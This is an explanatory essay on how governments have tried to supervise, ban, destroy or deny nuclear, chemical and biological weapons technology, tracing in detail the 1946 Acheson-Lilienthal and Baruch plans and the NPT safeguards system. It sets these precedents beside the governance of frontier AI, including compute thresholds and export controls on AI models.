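# International supervision, prohibition and destruction of dangerous technologies, and what the precedents suggest for advanced AI

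## The ways governments have tried to control dangerous technologies

Since 1945 governments have several times judged a technology too dangerous to leave to whoever possessed it, beginning with atomic energy. In the 1940s "international control" meant placing a technology under an international body with binding powers over states. The United States briefly made this its official proposal for atomic energy, but the attempt failed. Governments later took mostly narrower measures against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They inspected some activities, banned some weapons, destroyed some stocks and restricted who could buy equipment or learn how to use it. People who want governments to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these cases as models, while their critics cite them as warnings.

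In June 2026, the US government used an export-control order to cut foreigners off from two models built by the American company Anthropic, then ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of their own products. Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) that the United States and China remained divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

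### Five responses

International ownership goes furthest. An international body owns and runs the dangerous facilities and materials, and nations keep only the safer work. A US government committee and its consultants, working under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed this in 1946 in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Their planned Atomic Development Authority would mine the uranium, run the production plants and do all the research on atomic explosives.

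Some agreements give a state materials, equipment or trade if it lets outsiders check what it does with them. The state keeps control of its facilities. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries may export nuclear material only if the recipient accepts safeguards, which use accounting and inspection to check whether anyone has diverted declared material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides the inspectors.

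A prohibition forbids anyone from having a technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for war, but it has no inspectors.

Governments can destroy dangerous technologies that already exist. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) confirmed that its members had destroyed the last chemical weapon in their declared stockpiles, and that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997.

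Denial means keeping the technology from others, either by secrecy or by export control, a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can go to foreigners. The classic example of secrecy is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricted nearly all information on making atomic weapons and the material in them. Rosenthal and Stern, in a 2019 chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, judge that it failed against its main target, the Soviet Union. The Soviets had already penetrated American secrecy during the war and had plenty of good scientists, and the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb could work. Export controls have a somewhat better reputation. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), from the Office of Technology Assessment,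 then a research office of the US Congress, says that they cannot fully stop the spread of weapons but do make it harder.

Governments rarely use just one of these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban, the destruction of stocks, inspection of industry and limits on trade, and the NPT includes export rules. Alliances and sanctions also restrain states, but they affect a government's desire for a weapon rather than its ability to make one.

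### What it takes to make each kind of weapon

How well these controls work depends a good deal on engineering. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) argues that control of these weapons depends on how hard they are to manufacture and how easy a weapons programme is to detect. Governments have far more opportunity to control a slow, difficult step that most countries cannot manage without help than one that any competent laboratory can carry out with common equipment. The costs below are the office's 1993 estimates, so the differences between them are more informative than the figures themselves.

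A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain the bomb's chain reaction. Uranium ore is easy to obtain, but bomb-grade material is not. A state must either separate uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238 or produce plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically from the used fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment called this the greatest single obstacle for most countries. The cheapest route to one bomb a year, followed openly and without international controls, cost about $200 million. A larger secret programme could cost ten to fifty times as much and still fail or be discovered. A device with less than a critical mass of material produces no nuclear explosion. The plants tend to be conspicuous, but they are not always easy to detect. Iraq spent billions on several enrichment methods, and Western intelligence agencies missed one of them entirely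 before the 1991 Gulf War.

A technology is dual use if its peaceful and harmful uses draw on the same materials, equipment or knowledge. In nuclear technology, this overlap is found in a fairly small number of expensive facilities. An enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and an ordinary power reactor produces plutonium as it runs. Because there are few such facilities, one that handles nuclear material outside safeguards in an NPT member without nuclear weapons would probably indicate an illegal weapons programme.

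Biological weapons use living agents that multiply, or toxins that living things produce. Because the agents multiply, a government can grow a large stock from a small culture in days or weeks instead of keeping one, and a few kilograms can be enough to matter in war. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that production for a large arsenal might cost less than $10 million, using published methods and commercially available equipment. Turning the agents into a reliable weapon is harder and adds to the cost. Microbes lose potency in storage and when dispersed, and building a munition with a predictable military effect is a serious engineering problem, which the United States had solved by the 1960s.

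Nearly everything in this field is dual use. Vaccine research and weapons research require the same knowledge and laboratory techniques, and in 1993 no outward sign clearly separated the two. The office did note that the biotechnology industry was still young, so an inspector would have had relatively few legitimate sites to tell apart from illegitimate ones. Three decades of growth in the industry have removed most of that advantage.

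Chemical weapons start from ordinary industrial chemicals. The clearest example is chlorine, which OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes as very widely used in industry around the world and recently used as a weapon. Nerve agents are harder to make because some production steps involve highly corrosive or reactive substances, and a sophisticated plant for them cost perhaps $30 million to $50 million. A chemical agent kills roughly in proportion to the amount dispersed, so a militarily useful arsenal requires hundreds of tons, which someone has to make, store and load into munitions.

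Civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one, and some could switch to making nerve agents within weeks or months. An inspector who finds that a plant could make a weapon therefore learns almost nothing about whether its owner intends to. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by defining a weapon by its purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can legally keep a tank of chlorine, but the same tank would be a chemical weapon if it were held for an attack. Toxins such as ricin fall under both this treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

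Knowing that a technology is dual use is little help in predicting whether states can agree to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe observe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so states want to curb a costly military competition without losing the civilian benefits. States have nonetheless agreed to limits on reactors, rockets, aircraft and warships. It is more useful to know where a technology's military and civilian uses overlap and whether an outsider can tell them apart.

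### What a frontier AI system is made of

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At its centre is a file containing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model passes data through layers of simple processing nodes, and that each weight is the strength of a connection between two nodes. An algorithm, not an engineer, sets these strengths during training. When the model makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts them to improve its performance, over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound.

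The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and by rewarding the outputs they want. They then add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools for browsing the web. ChatGPT, for instance, is the product that OpenAI built around GPT-5 and other models. A person who obtains only a model's weights can run it without the filters.

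Compute is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. It appeals to people looking for an AI counterpart to fissile material because chips are physical, expensive and countable. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) advocate a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs and name the nuclear and chemical regimes among their models. They would measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. Runs above an initial threshold, such as 10²⁵ operations, would draw closer scrutiny. They acknowledge that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, which is the main weakness of any such threshold.

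Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but imitating one can cost far less. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot advance the frontier on its own, but it does spread what others have achieved. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas each additional kilogram of enriched uranium takes as much work as the last. In this one respect, a weights file is closer to a microbial culture, which is easy to multiply once someone has managed to obtain it.

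Companies release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and customers use the model over the internet. The company can then monitor use, tighten its safeguards or shut the service off. When the US order reached Anthropic on 12 June, the company disabled both models for all its customers by the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The alternative is to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can study it, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Companies also keep some models for their own staff, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about these.

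Nearly all the developers of advanced AI are private companies. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have all released open-weight models. A UN scientific panel estimated in July that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15% (The Next Web, 2026). By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe point out in another extract collected by AI Safety Fundamentals that states funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was still unclear. AI became a major commercial technology before governments seriously discussed controlling it.

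### Who held the technology when control was proposed

In 1946 only the US government had the atomic bomb. By the time of the later treaties, several states had the weapons those treaties covered, and private industry had many of the ingredients. In June 2026 a single firm held the AI technology in question.

| Technology | Who held it | What was proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | One state, the United States | International ownership of mines, plants and explosives research | Never adopted; the Soviet Union opposed it |
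| Nuclear materials and reactors, from 1970 | Several states and their industries | Peaceful trade in exchange for safeguards | Nine nuclear-armed states by 2023, three of them new since 1970 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Several states | A complete ban, without inspectors | In force since 1975; the Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Several states; industry held the ingredients | A ban, destruction of stocks and inspection of industry | All declared stocks destroyed by July 2023; four states outside the treaty; some use since |
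| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | One firm | A US order barring access by foreign nationals | In force on 12 June, ended on 30 June |
| Frontier AI in general, September 2026 | A few firms, mostly American and Chinese | International cooperation, urged at the Security Council | The United States and China divided over global guardrails |

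## International ownership: the 1946 plans for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy, after two years of vaguer schemes that mostly relied on sharing science and allowing inspections. The Soviet Union responded within days with its own plan, and the two governments never agreed on which of them should give something up first.

### From Bohr's warning to a UN commission

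Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, discussed the control of atomic energy with Winston Churchill in May 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of scientific information. It did not cover how to verify an agreement, in what order to carry it out, or what to do with existing plants and weapons. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

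Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944. They expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. They proposed to share the science with every country, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organisation carry out inspections. Their forecast was about right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

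In November 1945, Bush drew up a plan in stages. A UN agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research everywhere. UN inspection would follow, along with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps. Stages let each side test the other's good faith on something small before risking anything important.

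James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, adopted a version of this plan after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. His officials made one important change, allowing a later stage to begin before the earlier one had finished. Byrnes took the plan to Moscow in December 1945, and Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution creating it, *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946), on 24 January. The resolution required the commission to propose ways to exchange scientific information, keep atomic energy peaceful, eliminate atomic weapons and protect states that complied against those that cheated. It also required the commission to work in separate stages, completing each one successfully before starting the next. This was closer to Bush's strict sequence than to the looser one Byrnes had taken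 to Moscow.

### The idea of a nuclear-armed United Nations

Some people wanted to give the UN the bomb itself. Musto's *Atoms for Police* (2020) traces the idea to a handwritten note of May 1944, in which Conant imagined an international commission guarding an atomic arsenal in Canada with an air force and 10,000 men. Conant kept the note to himself. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota with presidential ambitions, made a similar proposal in public on 8 November 1945. Under his plan, the United States would supply 25 bombs to a UN air force with five bases around the world, and then all production would stop. A tax on international travel would pay for the air force.

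Stassen was trying to solve a problem with bans. If every law-abiding country gave up the bomb, a small country that cheated could make demands of the great powers. With five UN bases, the cheating country could not knock them all out at once. But Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, asked where anyone would agree to put the bases, and what would happen if another Hitler captured them. He also thought the bomb was useless for police work. If the US government secretly broke the ban, he argued, the UN could punish it only by killing huge numbers of innocent Americans, which would unite the country against the UN.

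Governments had their own objections. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, pointed out that any of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to shield an aggressor, including itself. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the Security Council had no territory of its own, so whichever countries hosted the bombs would have ready-made weapons for a surprise attack. They also wanted to keep the American monopoly. Officials under Eisenhower revived the idea in 1956, and disarmament plans under Kennedy briefly included it, but nothing came of it. Planners who wanted an international body to own plants instead of bombs faced the same problem with host countries.

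### Why inspection alone would fail

In January 1946 Byrnes put his deputy, Dean Acheson, in charge of a committee on atomic policy, and the committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Three others were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell. The fifth was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, who taught the others the physics and wrote most of the text.

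In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that they had first looked for a workable inspection system. They concluded unanimously that no such system would work as long as nations kept their own plants and merely promised not to make bombs.

Part of the reasoning was technical. Because nuclear technology is dual use, inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owner meant to do with its product, at every stage from the mine onwards. A single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors to offer any real hope of catching a diversion of material. They would have to check people of any rank as well as meters and accounts, and someone would have to keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. Inspectors would also fall behind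 the technology, because they could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The consultants gave more weight to the human problems with inspection. They thought good scientists would not want a job auditing and looking for bad faith, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Americans would resent large numbers of foreigners with special privileges prying into their factories as much as anyone else would. Every inspection would publicly challenge the host government's honesty. Each country would also worry that its rivals were cheating, and so have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

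The consultants still wanted inspection, but they wanted to make the inspector's job much smaller by changing what was illegal. Under their plan, only an international authority could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be a violation whatever its owner said it was for. An inspector would learn very little from finding a mine if nations were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The same reasoning applied to reactors that make plutonium. The consultants called the opening of an unauthorized mine a "red light", since other governments could act on it without waiting to see where the ore went.

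This is the best idea in the plan, and it relied on the fact that nobody could release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium. Thorium could help, but only with uranium to start the process. The consultants also believed that rich deposits of both occurred only in special geological conditions, so an authority would have a limited number of places to watch.

### What the Authority would own, license and inspect

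The Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and own everything its mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors produced. It would also have a monopoly on explosives research, because the consultants wanted it to learn of any new route to a bomb before anyone else did, in time to extend its controls. They did not expect much peaceful benefit from this research.

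Nations and private firms would do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, build small research reactors and eventually run certain power stations. They would submit reactor designs for approval and lease the fuel, which would remain the Authority's property. The international plants would also produce a lot of power as a by-product. The consultants estimated that if atomic power grew large, the Authority would supply about half of it.

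Most formal inspection would be of raw materials, and geologists would resurvey regions as knowledge improved. The Authority's engineers would also visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would see what was happening there. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this last suggestion needed much more work.

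The consultants planned for the possibility that the whole arrangement would collapse. In 1946 all the big plants were in the United States, so other countries had only America's good intentions to rely on. The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". They did not think the Authority could defend a plant against its host country, and described any UN guard as little more than a token. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would be protected by having similar plants on theirs.

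This insurance meant building plants for bomb material in countries that had none. In *The Baruch Plan*, the speech presenting the official American version, Baruch (1946) estimated that another country would need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, and less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants made a breakdown less one-sided, but an arms race could then start much faster afterwards.

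### The mistake about denaturing

The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on "denaturing". The Authority would mix its uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. The mixture would still work in a reactor but could not readily be used in a bomb. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so individual nations could be allowed to hold denatured fuel.

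Barnard and colleagues said that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort and skill, but newspaper readers got the impression that denaturing was a much stronger safeguard. On 9 April 1946 twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a correction, which the Atomic Archive website reproduces under the title *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They explained that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it could take months. Some denatured materials could still be used to make a bomb, though a much weaker one. Two months later Baruch also told the UN that the public had overestimated denaturing.

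Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's reliance on denaturing misguided and state that it is not technically possible to make material that works in reactors but not in weapons. That is a little too sweeping for uranium. Mixing uranium-238 into uranium-235 does make it unusable in a bomb until someone separates the two again, so denaturing gives temporary protection. This was still a serious problem for the plan, which counted privately run power stations as safe only because their fuel was supposed to be denatured. Without that assumption, the Authority would have had to run far more of the industry or supervise it far more closely.

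The belief that uranium was scarce did not last either. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, which made control of the world's mines unworkable, as Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and had given the Authority the job of redrawing it, but they had been more confident that uranium was scarce.

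### Who goes first

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiators but insisted that control of raw materials come first, because everything else depended on it. The United States could go on making bombs while governments discussed the plan and even after the Authority opened. If the effort collapsed at any point during the transition, they wrote, the United States would still be in a favourable position. Acheson's committee thought that what the Americans would have to reveal during the talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

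President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before doing so. He wanted a treaty that guaranteed punishment for violators and removed the five great powers' Security Council veto over that punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he also gave mining and refining to private industry, although his speech was vaguer and said the form of control would depend on the type of deposit. He presented the revised plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Under it, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working effectively and punishments were in place.

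Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Under the draft, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six months. Two committees would then study the exchange of information and the prevention of harmful uses.

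| | American plan (Baruch) | Soviet plan (Gromyko) |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | States ban atomic weapons |
| What the United States gives up | Some information early, then know-how and plants in stages; its bombs only once control works | All its bombs within three months |
| What the Soviet Union gives up | Secrecy about its uranium near the start; later, the right to run dangerous plants | The right to make bombs; it has none to destroy |
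| If the Soviet Union quits early | The United States still has its bombs and plants | The United States has its plants and know-how, but no bombs |
| If the United States quits early | The Soviet Union has revealed its deposits and has no bombs | Neither side has bombs, but the United States can make more sooner |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | National governments |
| Security Council veto | No veto over punishment | Veto stays |
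| Punishment | Swift penalties fixed in the treaty | National laws, with Security Council sanctions if no great power objects |

Both governments said they wanted a world without national atomic weapons, but they disagreed about who would be exposed on the way there. Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's first step as a survey of Soviet resources, and argue that it gave the Americans a "hidden U.S. veto": they could collect Soviet secrets, give up little, and walk away. Baruch's speech calls for a survey of uranium and thorium everywhere, not just in the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union was a closed country without a bomb, so it would give up more than the United States by letting surveyors in. The consultants had already created this imbalance by putting raw materials first. Baruch added the condition that American disarmament also wait for a system of punishment.

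Gromyko's order had the opposite fault. The Americans would destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building any. But the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and would have kept the plants to make more, whereas a country that has shown foreigners where its uranium is cannot take the information back. Destroying some bombs as each region opened to surveyors would have shared the risk more evenly, but neither opening plan included such a timetable.

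### The dispute over the veto

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country might build a bomb about a year after seizing a plant, which would leave no time for a long debate.

Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances". Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, explains that the Soviets thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. They were also wary of Western inspectors on their territory, and without the veto they could not have blocked sanctions over inspection.

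The Soviet position shifted during 1946. In July, Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone. He told the commission's control committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions, the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Atomic Energy Control*, though he added that no inspection could guarantee peace. By December he accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote, but the veto over punishment remained in dispute.

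The veto may not have been worth fighting over. Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, because the only serious sanction against a great power building atomic bombs would be the threat of war, which other countries could make with or without the Security Council. The same reasoning applies to Baruch's demand to remove the veto. The Council could then have ordered punishment, but some country would still have had to fight the Soviet Union to carry it out.

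### The vote of December 1946 and what followed

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), and the newspaper report by Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, show that it took place in the commission. The difference matters because the commission could only make recommendations. Its report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that the report proposed to remove.

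Kihss called the result a historic agreement and described the veto over punishment as the only major point of disagreement. But according to the cable, Gromyko had three main objections: the control system would not be fully under the Security Council, the veto proposal amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The Soviet Union had taken this last position in June and had not changed it after six months of talks. The Australians complained that Gromyko wanted to go back to the beginning.

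The Security Council reached no decision and returned the matter to the commission in March 1947. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, the commission submitted a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed it to keep going, and the talks continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The world's stock of atomic bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100, and it passed 10,000 by 1959. When governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they gave it a much weaker role than the one proposed for the Authority.

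### Could the two sides have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests across the world, and distrust had been growing since early 1945. In early 1946 the Soviets missed a deadline to withdraw their troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Truman lost interest by mid-year, having decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. On this account, American officials were by then negotiating mainly for propaganda, while the Soviets wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its atomic programme.

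A good deal of evidence suggests bad faith, or at least very weak commitment. Historians largely conclude that Baruch's team did not try harder because they preferred no deal to a softer one, expecting the United States to stay ahead for decades. The Joint Chiefs had said in January 1946 that the country should not destroy its bombs. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or desirable. Their attention does not prove they were sincere, since they would also have needed to follow the talks closely to run a propaganda campaign. Other countries were no more willing to do without the bomb. Attlee privately believed in 1945 that the Soviet Union and France were determined to build one,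 and he wanted one for Britain.

Critics of American diplomacy make a narrower case. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure, but that Americans should still ask why they had failed in something so important to them. He thought the United States should have dealt directly with the Soviet leadership instead of relying on a UN forum with little real power. In his view the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Wu faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. If these critics are right, nobody found out how much the Soviet Union would have conceded.

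Secrecy made things worse, though it is hard to tell by how much. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, usually told people that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought it would take far less time, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. Groves was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not mention to those who doubted him. Truman believed him, and so had little reason to trade away a monopoly he expected to last. A simple check on Groves's estimate would have been to compare the cost of the American bomb project with the size of the Soviet economy. In 1946 that economy produced roughly 14 times what the whole project had cost, according to a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman.

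Even American war planners did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a plan that called for 196, many times the number in existence. When news of Soviet atomic spying broke the following month, American support for international control fell sharply, and even scientists became more cautious about backing it.

The argument that any one of several causes would have prevented a deal is convincing for the second half of 1946, when the Soviet Union was racing to build a bomb and the United States had decided to keep its own. It is weaker for late 1945, when Stalin had just agreed to the UN commission, American policy was changing from month to month, and Byrnes was offering stages that could overlap. A deal was unlikely even then, but fewer people had made up their minds.

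### The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history for people thinking about AI and other powerful technologies. They are struck first by how far such a radical idea got. Less than a year after using the bomb, the US government officially proposed to hand its most powerful weapon and the industry behind it to an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of Hiroshima, a widespread feeling after the war that ordinary politics had failed, and the enormous prestige of the atomic scientists.

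Zaidi and Dafoe warn that much of the support for international control was thin. People backed it for different reasons, and the hard-headed officials whose support counted most, such as Baruch and perhaps Truman, dropped it quickly. Coalitions still helped. Acheson's group had allies in several camps, whereas Byrnes left powerful, sceptical members of Congress out of his effort in late 1945, and they undermined it. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office. Stimson, for example, made his strongest appeal for international control in September 1945, just before he retired.

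Public opinion also mattered, but it was ambivalent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Scientists could explain the technology and write a detailed plan, and they predicted how long the American monopoly would last far more accurately than Groves did. They were less good at politics. The diplomat George Kennan found them "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and they could not respond effectively when Truman gave Baruch the power to rewrite their work. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend time finding political allies, even at the expense of some research.

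Their other lessons are more sobering. Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, and governments should be slow to extend that secrecy. Policy results from confusion, egos and domestic politics more often than from grand strategy. A workable agreement is hard to reach, and a country can lose some of its technological or diplomatic advantage just by trying for one.

They also warn against reading too much into the outcome, because it is a single case ("n=1") and one large shock at the right moment could have changed it. This is in slight tension with their view that failure was overdetermined, but both can be true if the shock would have had to be very large. Their evidence is also mostly American, because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions. They therefore recommend learning from how people formed beliefs and made choices along the way, and they list many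 ways in which AI differs from the atomic bomb. The failure of 1946 is good evidence that governments can want a technology controlled and still be unable to agree on who disarms first, but it is much weaker evidence that they would fail again.

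## Inspection in exchange for access: the nuclear safeguards system

After the talks of the 1940s failed, the United States dropped international ownership and proposed instead that countries could have nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they let inspectors check how they used it. The system that grew out of this proposal consists largely of inspecting nationally owned plants, which the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's consultants had unanimously rejected. Its aim is more modest than theirs. If a country takes material for a bomb, inspectors try to notice early enough for other governments to react. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this system in mind.

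### The bargain

President Eisenhower proposed the trade in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs by then, so American secrecy protected less and less. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, farming and medicine. He hoped the contributions would also leave less material for bombs.

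The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded in 1957. It never became much of a bank for nuclear material, because exporters preferred to deal directly with their customers. In its early years it inspected only the reactors and fuel that governments placed under its safeguards, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another with none. Some exporters required little more than a promise of peaceful use. Canada agreed on those terms in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear explosion in 1974, which it described as peaceful.

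The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, closed this gap for the countries that joined. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Under the treaty they may keep their weapons but must not give them to anyone else or help others to make them. All other members promise never to make or acquire them, and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the members promise to share. All members, including the five, promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

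Lawrence Weiler, one of the American negotiators, explained how these terms came about in *Lawrence Weiler* (Kimball and Atlas, 2017). The negotiators wanted to stop the spread of the bomb and to limit the number of nuclear powers that would have to agree on any later arms treaty. The Soviets would not discuss limits on long-range weapons until they knew that West Germany would not get the bomb. The first American and Soviet drafts did not include the right to peaceful technology. Countries without the bomb insisted on it because they did not want the treaty to divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots, and Weiler doubted that there would have been a treaty without it. Japan worried that inspectors would interfere with its nuclear power industry, so the Americans sent about six people to reassure it.

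Many countries without the bomb complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. The treaty only requires members to "pursue negotiations in good faith", with no deadline, and Weiler admitted that the drafters had left themselves "some squidgy room". The treaty originally ran for 25 years, a limit he called the last concession the negotiators made to secure it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states gave up the chance to let it lapse. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear powers in the treaty still have the bomb. Frustration over this helped produce a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

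Weiler agreed that these countries had reason to be disappointed, but he blamed slow progress by governments, not the treaty. I think the treaty's text deserves some of the blame.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, outsiders can check only the promise made by the states without nuclear weapons, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and find out if some is missing. They have no way to measure whether the nuclear-armed states are keeping their promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

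### From declaration to the Security Council

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then declares its nuclear facilities, their designs and the material in each. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors compare each building with its drawings, because an unexplained pipe or side room could be used to remove material.

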